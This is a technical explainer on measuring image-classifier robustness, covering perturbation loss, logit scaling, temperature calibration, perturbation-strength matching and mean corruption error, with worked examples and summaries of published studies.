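Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. Confidence in the correct class lacks this property. Suppose 70% of the blurry images that look a certain way are trucks and the rest are cars. A classifier that gives truck a probability of 0.7 has an average confidence in the correct class of 0.58. One that always gives truck a probability of 1 averages 0.70, although its cross-entropy is infinite.

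All the scores that use a correct label take it from the clean image. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* also defines an "error-region" loss, which uses the true class of the perturbed image instead, but notes that this class is usually unavailable.

### The effect of doubling the logits

Consider a two-class model in which the correct class leads by 2 logits on every clean image. A perturbation leaves half of the images unchanged and reverses the lead on the other half, so that the correct class trails by 2. Now multiply every logit by two, or by five. No predicted label changes, on clean or perturbed images, but most of the scores do:

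| | Original logits | Logits × 2 | Logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate after perturbation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| Perturbation loss | 1.127 | 2.018 | 5.000 |
| Loss increase | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Confidence drop, correct class | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Brier score after perturbation | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The loss increase grows in exact proportion to the logits. When a lead of $m$ turns into a deficit of $m$, the loss rises by

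$$\ln(1+e^{m}) - \ln(1+e^{-m}) = m$$

and since this happens to half of the images, the average increase is $m/2$. Confidence drop and the Brier score also depend on the scale of the logits, but they approach a limit. Dividing by a reference model's result would not help, because the ratio would still double with the logits.

Perturbation loss combines how often the classifier is wrong with how confident it is when wrong, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the average. Suppose 990 images out of 1,000 have a loss of 0.05, and on the other ten the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one in a million. The mean loss is 0.188, and 74% of it comes from those ten images. They could add at most 0.01 to the average confidence drop and 0.02 to the Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to very small probabilities as a drawback of cross-entropy. Adversarial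 images produce many very large losses, so they can dominate a combined score.

Loss increase and confidence drop have the opposite problem, because they can make a classifier look robust simply because it is never confident. Dividing the logits in the example by 100 would reduce the loss increase to 0.01 and the confidence drop to 0.005, although half of the perturbed images would still have the wrong label. The perturbation loss would be 0.69, the same as for guessing, so a tester should report that loss, or the clean loss, next to any increase.

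This matters in practice because training methods differ in how confident they make a classifier. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained networks on adversarial images with increasing perturbation budgets. As the budget grew, the correct class's lead over the other classes shrank towards zero on more test images. The networks became more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. A small confidence drop in such a network may be due partly to robustness and partly to low initial confidence.

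Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided class probabilities in their stability score for this reason, citing differences in calibration between models. They count changed labels and also offer a finer measure, the top-5 distance, which increases when the classifier's five most likely classes change order or drop off the list. This distance can detect some changes before the predicted label changes, and rescaling the logits does not affect it because their order stays the same.

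### Rescaling the logits

Another solution is to put all classifiers on a comparable scale before computing the loss. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more so. The tester chooses the value of $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held out from both training and testing. If one classifier's logits are double another's on every image, its temperature will also be double, and their rescaled losses will be identical.

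Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 80 of every 100 images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

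$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of images in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a fifth of the images fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, that bin adds 0.04.

The table shows some of their results on clean CIFAR-100 images:

| Network | Error rate | Loss before rescaling | Loss after rescaling |
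|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00% | 1.343 | 1.057 |
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

Almost a third of ResNet-110's loss came from overconfidence that rescaling by a single number could correct, and this reduced its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Wide ResNet-32 had a lower loss than ResNet-110 before rescaling. Afterwards the order reversed and matched their error rates, although the remaining difference is too small to mean much. LeNet-5, a small, old network, makes many more mistakes than ResNet-110, but its loss was only 11% higher before rescaling.

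Loss and error can move in opposite directions during training. When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, there was a period in which its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. The network classified more images correctly, but its probabilities became less accurate.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that losses should only be compared at each model's best temperature, since the ranking may otherwise be arbitrary. In one ImageNet experiment, averaging predictions over several altered copies of each image made a group of networks look worse before the temperature was fitted and better afterwards. When there are no spare labelled images, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and score the other half with it. They repeat this five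 times and average the results.

Their results also suggest that on clean images, rescaled loss ranks models much as accuracy does, so it may add little. Across their models, the correlation between accuracy and log-likelihood (the negative of the loss) was above 0.86 before rescaling and above 0.95 after it. They did not test perturbed images, where confidence can be wrong in ways it is not on clean images.

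ECE cannot replace perturbation loss, because a classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. An example is a classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1.

### Rescaled losses on perturbed images

A temperature that suits clean images is often too low for perturbed ones, because the classifier makes more mistakes without becoming correspondingly less confident. Take a two-class model that is right on 95% of clean images and 70% of perturbed ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the predicted class always leads by 6 logits:

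| Temperature | Lead after rescaling | Clean loss | Perturbation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 6.00 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Best for clean images | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Best for perturbed images | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The temperature chosen on clean images halves the perturbation loss, but the model's confidence on perturbed images is still 0.95, while its accuracy is only 70%. This overconfidence accounts for 0.32 of the remaining loss of 0.93. The temperature chosen on perturbed images removes the overconfidence and lowers the loss to 0.61, but it doubles the loss on clean images.

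Real networks show the same problem. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, fitted the temperature of a vision transformer on clean CIFAR-100 images and then applied it to images with 15 types of corruption. They also tested their own method, which gives each image its own temperature according to how the classifier's confidence on it ranks among the clean images. The table gives the ECE:

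| Images | No rescaling | Temperature scaling | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.79% | 9.43% | 2.26% |
| Severity 1 | 15.66% | 13.85% | 3.35% |
| Severity 3 | 22.55% | 19.92% | 5.42% |
| Severity 5 | 32.96% | 29.27% | 9.89% |

With temperature scaling, the calibration error at severity 5, the highest level, was three times as large as on clean images. Corruption is not the only reason the method failed here, because it barely helped on clean images either, unlike in the results of Guo and colleagues. The paper's own method did much better, though its error also more than quadrupled between clean images and severity 5.

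Ovadia and colleagues had better results with ordinary temperature scaling. They tested networks on 16 corruption types at five severities, with the temperature again fitted on clean images. The table gives medians over the 80 combinations:

| Data set and network | Score | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 1.120 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 |
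| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 2.912 | 2.837 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 |

On CIFAR-10, rescaling reduced the median cross-entropy by 22% and the median Brier score by only 8%, which fits the Brier score's weaker response to overconfidence. However, for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 combinations, ECE was still 0.18 or more after rescaling. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, had a median ECE of 0.037 without rescaling.

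A temperature fitted on clean images sometimes makes calibration worse on corrupted ones. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) found this for a vision transformer on several ImageNet-C corruptions, including snow, shot noise and JPEG compression.

One remedy is to fit the temperature on perturbed images. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) used perturbations of random type and strength, which lowered the average calibration error on shifted test images for every network tested. However, this usually worsens calibration on ordinary images, as in the two-class example. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) often found this trade-off in 420 models trained on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as a different hospital scanner. It also reports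 that classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, so the problem may be smaller for many current systems.

The best way to measure perturbation loss is probably to fit one temperature per classifier on clean images and use it for every perturbation. This removes arbitrary differences in logit scale without hiding overconfidence that the perturbation causes. A separate temperature for each perturbation would hide that overconfidence, and a camera system could apply the right one only if it could identify the perturbation. If the developers have already fixed a temperature for the deployed system, the tester should also report the loss at that temperature, since it produces the probabilities that users will see.

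### Studies that record confidence

The main argument for recording loss or confidence is that they can show a classifier weakening before it makes mistakes. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this effect in four networks that label blood cells as healthy or infected with malaria. They selected 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and added Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur at six strengths. Two of the networks gave these results:

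| Network | Perturbation | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 100% | 0.965 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Salt-and-pepper, 5% of pixels | 100% | 0.870 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Salt-and-pepper, 30% of pixels | 63% | 0.664 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 100% | 0.971 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.898 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 0.826 |

Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that confidence falls faster than accuracy, so a clinic could use low confidence to decide when a person should check the result. The second row supports this, since EfficientNet's confidence fell by almost 0.1 while it made no errors. But the pattern reverses under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the vision transformer's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points and its confidence by only 0.145. A clinic relying on confidence would get a weak warning when the network was doing little better than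 guessing.

The confidence figures also do not fit the study's definition of confidence as the probability of the correct class. With two classes, this probability cannot exceed 0.5 on an image that the network gets wrong, so a network with 57% accuracy can average at most 0.785. The reported 0.826 is therefore more likely to be the probability of the predicted class. If so, the network was very confident in many wrong answers, and the drop in confidence for the correct class, or the loss, would have been much larger than the table suggests.

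The results also depend on which images are used and how many. Using only correctly classified images sets the initial accuracy at 100%, although these networks normally classify about 96% of images correctly. Part of the initial drop in accuracy may come from borderline images that the network had classified correctly by luck. With 100 images, an accuracy of 57% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

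Larger comparisons confirm that accuracy and calibration can fail separately. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models under corruption and measured how much worse they became at telling classes apart and how much their calibration error rose. Across 43 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between the two was 0.63. On a set of skin images, for example, two models still separated the classes well while their calibration error rose by about 0.1, which an error rate alone could miss.

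Rescaling can repair this kind of miscalibration, but it cannot restore information that the perturbation has destroyed. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives this as the reason temperature scaling failed on degraded images in its tests. If a network assigns the same confidence to its right and wrong answers, a new temperature changes that confidence for both.

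Cross-entropy and confidence drop don't show which wrong class the classifier is moving towards. This matters because mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than mistaking it for a give-way sign. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, therefore kept all ten probabilities for each handwritten digit. They applied 12 perturbations, including Gaussian noise, fog and snow, at ten strengths, producing 1.2 million images. For each pair of digits, they calculated how close the probabilities for images of one digit came to the typical output for the other. Their measure uses only the closest image for each pair, so one unusual image can determine the result.

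### What to save and report

Saving the logits for every image lets a tester compute the loss, confidence drop and error rate later. For 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, the logits take up about 200 megabytes for each perturbation at each severity. A tester who saves only the predicted labels, or only the average loss, cannot change the temperature later.

Calculating the loss directly from the logits, as $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, is safer than calculating the probability first, because the probability can round to zero and make the loss infinite. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them beforehand avoids overflow. Some programs prevent an infinite loss by replacing very small probabilities with a minimum such as $10^{-7}$, but this caps the loss at 16.1 without warning.

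The main score should depend on how the system uses the classifier. If a sorting machine acts only on the predicted label, the error rate should be the main score, and the loss is useful mainly as an early warning. If a car slows down or asks the driver to take over when confidence is low, the probabilities also need to be reliable, so perturbation loss or the Brier score is a better choice. The average loss is easier to interpret alongside the error rate, the clean loss and the median loss. For example, a mean far above the median suggests that a few confident mistakes account for most of the average loss.

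For adversarial perturbations, the tester has to set the temperature before running the attack, because the temperature can change which image has the highest loss. In the earlier example with two altered versions of a truck image, the loss was 1.08 for the version still labeled as a truck and 0.73 for the version labeled as a car, so the attack chose the truck version. If every logit were ten times as large, the losses would be 0.91 and 1.17, and the attack would choose the car version.

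## Putting different perturbations and models on a common scale

The standard deviation σ sets the strength of Gaussian noise, the density β sets that of haze, and the budget ε limits that of an adversarial perturbation. These parameters are not directly comparable, so there is no obvious β that is as strong as σ = 0.1. Severity levels do not solve this problem. Severity 3 is the middle of five settings for both snow and noise, but nothing in ImageNet-C makes the two equally hard.

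Before the test, a tester can choose perturbation strengths that are equal by some stated measure. Afterwards, the tester can rescale the results to account for some perturbations being harder than others, or for models that perform differently on clean images. Both kinds of adjustment can change which model ranks higher.

### Matching by image similarity

The simplest approach is to compare each perturbed image with its original and choose strengths that change the image equally. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) does this with the mean squared error (MSE) between the two images. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

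$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means more similar images. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

Without clipping, Gaussian noise has an MSE of σ², so σ = 0.1 gives 20 dB. An adversarial perturbation that moves every pixel value by the full budget has an MSE of ε², so ε = 8/255 gives 30 dB. By this measure, noise with σ = ε is as strong as the attack, but the noise experiments showed that random noise on a large image may have to be hundreds of times as long as an adversarial perturbation to do the same harm.

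PSNR is also a poor measure of haze, because it depends on the change in brightness as well as the loss of contrast. Suppose half the pixels in an image are 0.2, half are 0.6, and everything is at the same distance. With an airlight of 1, the PSNR is 20 dB when haze reduces the contrast to 84% of its original value, but with an airlight of 0.5, the haze has to reduce the contrast to 55% to give the same PSNR.

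The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m_xm_y + C_1}{m_x^2+m_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2c_{xy}+C_2}{v_x+v_y+C_2}$$

Here $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the mean pixel values of the window in the original and the perturbed image, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the variances, and $c_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants, usually $C_1$ = 0.0001 and $C_2$ = 0.0009, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

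SSIM depends heavily on the scene, so two photographs with the same noise can have very different scores. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.22 in a patch of smooth sky with a variance of 0.001, but about 0.89 in a patch of foliage with a variance of 0.04.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measured how much each ImageNet-C severity level changes photographs from COCO, an object detection data set. The table lists some of the paper's PSNR values beside AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published as averages over the five levels.

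| Corruption | PSNR, severity 3 | Mean PSNR, severities 1–5 | AlexNet error, severities 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 11.2 dB | 11.2 dB | 86.7% |
| Fog | 12.3 dB | 12.6 dB | 81.9% |
| Brightness | 12.9 dB | 14.2 dB | 56.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 dB | 16.2 dB | 88.6% |
| Motion blur | 20.2 dB | 20.7 dB | 78.6% |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 dB | 26.4 dB | 60.7% |

At severity 3, snow has almost three times the squared error of noise, yet AlexNet makes slightly more mistakes under noise. Brightening changes the pixels more than noise does but is far less harmful. The two data sets contain different photographs, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

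The same measurements show that a higher level does not always mean a larger change. The PSNR for snow barely changes between levels 2 and 3. For elastic transformation, it rises from 12.8 dB at level 2 to 18.7 dB at level 3, so by this measure level 3 is much milder.

Which of two corruptions ranks as stronger can depend on the measure. LPIPS compares images through the internal signals of a trained neural network, and a higher value means a larger difference. At severity 3, LPIPS is 0.51 for noise and 0.31 for fog, but PSNR ranks fog as the stronger of the two. The taxonomy therefore uses all three measures to describe the image, not to predict how hard a task will be.

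### Calibrated severities with unequal difficulty

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate severities in advance by similarity. They studied classifiers that score an image on a list of named concepts, then choose a class from those scores. Four of their ten corruptions came from ImageNet-C, and they designed the other six to imitate faults such as dead pixels, lost scan lines and dirt on the lens.

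Before running any model, Zhang and colleagues set the strengths of these six perturbations by measuring PSNR and SSIM on 500 images. They aimed for a PSNR of about 25 dB at severity 1, and for 12–14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at severity 5. The table shows the values they obtained at severity 5, with the accuracy of one of their models on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. On clean images, that model's accuracy was 70% on ImageNet and 76% on CUB.

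| Corruption, severity 5 | PSNR (ImageNet) | SSIM (ImageNet) | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch masking | 11.8 dB | 0.67 | 47% | 16% |
| Sparse occlusion | 12.3 dB | 0.61 | 38% | 17% |
| Dropout on a regular grid | 12.2 dB | 0.28 | 38% | 26% |
| Row and column dropout | 12.3 dB | 0.36 | 35% | 21% |
| Random pixel dropout | 12.8 dB | 0.30 | 23% | 14% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 11.4 dB | 0.14 | 18% | 17% |

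The PSNR values are within 1.4 dB of one another, but accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 18% to 47%. SSIM missed its target for several corruptions, but that cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of pixel dropout, which nearly match on both measures. Accuracy was 38% with a quarter of the pixels removed on a regular grid, but only 23% with 22% removed at random.

JPEG compression, which Zhang and colleagues took unchanged from ImageNet-C, has a PSNR of 24.7 dB and an SSIM of 0.71 at severity 5, so by both measures it changes images less than patch masking. Yet accuracy was 24% under JPEG compression and 47% under patch masking. Zhang and colleagues state that severity levels are comparable within a corruption type, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across types.

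How hard a corruption is also depends on the classes. Patch masking was the mildest of the ten corruptions on ImageNet but one of the harsher ones on birds. This may be because a black square can hide the markings that separate two bird species, while a dog with a square over its back is still recognizable as a dog. Corruption strengths that are equally hard on one data set may need to be adjusted for another.

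Similarity scores from different papers may not be comparable either. For Gaussian noise at severity 3, Zhang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.34, while the taxonomy gives 0.97. The two groups probably computed SSIM with different settings, because different photographs could not plausibly produce such a large gap.

### Equal accuracy loss on a reference model

A tester who wants the perturbations to be equally difficult can pick a reference classifier and a target, such as a loss of 10 percentage points of accuracy, and then adjust σ, β and ε separately until each perturbation reaches that target.

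Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, put one adversarial attack and six other perturbations, including Gaussian noise, blur and occlusion, on a common scale. They set each perturbation to lower a ResNet-152 network's accuracy by 10 points on each of five data sets, while keeping the images recognisable to people. Within each data set, the standard deviation of the drops across perturbations was at most 0.26 points.

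In a follow-up, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, reported how much the images had changed when CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about 10 points:

| Perturbation | Drop in accuracy (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 10.2 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.1 | 11.79 |
| Blur | 10.5 | 18.2 |
| Elastic deformation | 10.6 | 54.31 |
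| Occlusion | 10.2 | 199.73 |
| Wave distortion | 10.2 | 602.61 |

The wave distortion has roughly 30,000 times the squared error of the adversarial perturbation, a difference of about 45 dB in PSNR. It shifts parts of the picture sideways, so almost every pixel changes, but the object remains easy to recognise. Matching the two by PSNR would have made the attack overwhelming or the wave distortion invisible.

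Two perturbations that are equally hard for one model may not be equally hard for another. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) chose an $L_\infty$ attack and an $L_2$ attack that were about equally hard for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which was 45.7% accurate under the $L_2$ attack. An ordinary network was 8% accurate under the $L_\infty$ attack and 66% accurate under the $L_2$ attack. The adversarially trained network had learned from $L_\infty$ attacks, so the $L_\infty$ attack had to be large to be as hard for it as the $L_2$ attack, and an attack that large overwhelmed the ordinary network.

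The match may also hold only at the chosen strength. Zhang and colleagues found that patch masking and row-and-column dropout both left 65% accuracy at severity 1. At severity 5, their accuracies differed by 12 points, although their PSNR values were still within 1 dB of each other.

If the reference model is also one of the models under test, its accuracy drops by the same amount under every perturbation by construction, so the test cannot show that it is weak against snow in particular. Using a separate reference model avoids this. If the test records loss, the tester can match perturbations by the increase in loss instead of the drop in accuracy, because equal drops in accuracy do not guarantee equal increases in loss.

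### Matching by human performance

Human performance provides a reference that does not depend on any network. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers with 7,718 online participants under 14 corruptions. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 broad categories. The study collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

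They did not use fixed severity levels, because one setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening a dark photograph may make an object easier to see, while the same setting washes out a photograph that is already bright. Instead they used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives the corruption. Their scale of visual change is

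$$v = \max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

so 0 means no visible damage and 1 means that no information is left. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw an image and a corruption setting at random, apply the corruption and compute $v$.
2. Group the corrupted images by $v$, and find the accuracy of the people or the network in each group.
3. Fit a smooth curve through these accuracies that can only fall as $v$ rises.
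4. Take the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy when all amounts of visual change count equally.

By this measure, ImageNet-C's five fixed levels leave part of the range untested, and Shen and colleagues found weaknesses that those levels had missed.

To compare a network's curve $m(v)$ with the human curve $h(v)$, they calculate how much of human performance the network reproduces:

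$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,h(v)-m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}$$

A value of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every amount of visual change. A companion index, MRSI, is the share of the area under the network's accuracy curve that lies above the human curve.

Suppose people have an accuracy of 0.95 over the lighter half of the scale and 0.55 over the heavier half, and a network has 0.85 and 0.65. Both average 0.75, so comparing averages shows no difference. HMRI is 0.93 because the network is less accurate than people under light corruption, and MRSI is 0.07 because it is more accurate under heavy corruption. No network in the study matched people over the whole range, and the few that exceeded them at some levels did so by small margins.

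A tester could use such curves to pick, for each perturbation, the strength at which human accuracy falls to a chosen level. Networks would still do worse under some perturbations than others. Shen and colleagues found that several kinds of noise affected people about equally but networks differently. A safety test should arguably show such differences, because if two perturbations leave the object equally visible to people, a higher loss under one of them points to a weakness in the classifier.

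Human matching covers only part of what a combined score may need. Of Gaussian noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations, the study tested only Gaussian noise. VIF is also unsuitable for distortions that move parts of the image. Small adversarial perturbations are harder to match, because people barely notice them at values of ε that defeat most networks. An ε large enough to lower human accuracy would be far beyond the usual 4/255 or 8/255, so ε has to be chosen on some other basis, such as what an attacker could realistically change.

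### When severity 5 hides the object

Human performance also sets a sensible upper limit on perturbation strength, because other severe corruptions can hide the object, as dense haze or snow can. Whether severity 5 is too strong depends on the image and the corruption. A patch covering 30% of the picture can completely hide a small bird but leave most of a truck visible, and JPEG compression at severity 5 rarely hides anything.

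Images in which the perturbation hides the object distort comparisons between perturbations. If snow at severity 5 hides many objects and JPEG compression at severity 5 hides none, the difference in loss depends partly on how the severity levels were set and partly on how robust the classifier is to each perturbation.

A tester can check this by showing people a sample of perturbed images with no time limit and dropping any perturbation level at which they often fail. A 200-millisecond viewing time would be too strict, because a person may miss an object at a glance and find it a second later. The tester should drop the same levels for every model.

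### Mean corruption error

Even after careful matching, some perturbations will be harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow for this by dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

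and mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Because mCE ignores clean performance, a model can score well simply by being more accurate on every image. The relative version measures how much worse a model becomes:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

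The relative mCE is again the average over corruption types. The original paper's formula has no brackets inside the sums, so a programmer could read it as subtracting the clean error only once. The published scores fit the version with brackets, which subtracts the clean error at every severity.

In 2019, ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on mCE (76.7) but worse on relative mCE (105.0). The table shows why, using approximate ResNet-50 errors under corruption calculated from the published scores and AlexNet's errors.

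| Images | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE of ResNet-50 | Relative CE of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5% | 23.9% | | |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78 | 101 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |
| All 15 corruptions | 78.9% | 61% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet under every corruption. But its clean error is also much lower, so its average rise in error, about 37 points, is slightly larger than AlexNet's 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

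This conclusion depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. If a corruption made both models wrong on every image, ResNet-50 would have a relative corruption error of 135, even though the two models would perform equally badly. Measuring the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps under corruption leads to the opposite conclusion, that ResNet-50 is more robust, since it keeps 51% and AlexNet keeps 37%.

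The relative version is also sensitive to corruptions that have little effect on AlexNet. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so a moderate rise in another model's error gives a large ratio. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG compression and a relative mCE of 117.9. Without JPEG compression, its relative mCE would be about 110.

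Models are easier to compare when mCE and relative mCE agree. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a larger network, has a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, so its advantage over AlexNet does not come only from better clean accuracy.

### How the reference model can decide a ranking

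Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do as the reference. That is true for putting the numbers on a scale, but the choice can decide which model wins. Suppose two models have these error rates:

| | Noise | Snow | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

Now divide by the errors of a reference model and average the two ratios:

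| Reference errors (noise, snow) | Score of A | Score of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.90, 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | B |

The reference model in effect sets the weight of each perturbation, so replacing it can change which model wins even if neither model has changed. Model A's advantage under noise is 0.20 and its disadvantage under snow is 0.15. Dividing a difference by a reference error of 0.90 gives a smaller result than dividing it by 0.40, so a reference model that is bad at noise makes A's advantage count for less. Model B wins whenever the reference error under noise is more than four thirds of the reference error under snow.

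AlexNet's errors vary enough to cause such a reversal, ranging from 56.5% under brightness to 92.3% under impulse noise, a ratio of 1.63. If the perturbations in the example were impulse noise and brightness, A would have the lower average error, but B would have the lower score after division by AlexNet's errors (0.61 against 0.64).

Researchers do not always use the same reference model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) defines mCE and relative mCE for any baseline model, which suits tests on medical or satellite images better than a fixed ImageNet network. However, mCE scores calculated against different baselines cannot be compared. Even AlexNet's errors differ slightly between studies because, as Fischer and Alemi point out, researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

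Fischer and Alemi report the plain average error alongside mCE, which is good practice because the plain average does not depend on a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the reference model's error for each perturbation, which also lets readers undo the division and try another reference.

### Correcting a loss for clean performance

The same choices arise when the score is cross-entropy loss. A tester can report the perturbation loss as it stands, subtract the clean loss, or divide by the clean loss. Three invented models show how much this matters:

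| Model | Clean loss | Perturbation loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Q | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 7 |
| R | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 110 |

Model R has the lowest loss on both clean and perturbed images, but by far the worst ratio. Model P has the highest loss in both conditions but looks best on both corrected scores. Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road would want R, if these losses reflect conditions there.

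The ratio becomes very large when the clean loss is near zero. If R's clean loss fell from 0.01 to 0.001 and nothing else changed, its ratio would rise from 110 to 1,100, so an improvement on clean images would look like a tenfold decline in robustness. The difference would rise only from 1.09 to about 1.10, and the perturbation loss would stay the same.

The scale of the logits makes this worse. In the earlier example, where a perturbation reversed the lead on half of the images, multiplying the logits by five raises the ratio from 8.9 to about 110,000 without changing any predicted label. Fitting a temperature first reduces this problem, but a very accurate classifier can still have a tiny clean loss.

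The difference is much more stable, and it measures how much loss the perturbation adds. But like the relative mCE, it can favour a model that already performs poorly on clean images, which is another reason to report the clean loss or the perturbation loss beside it.

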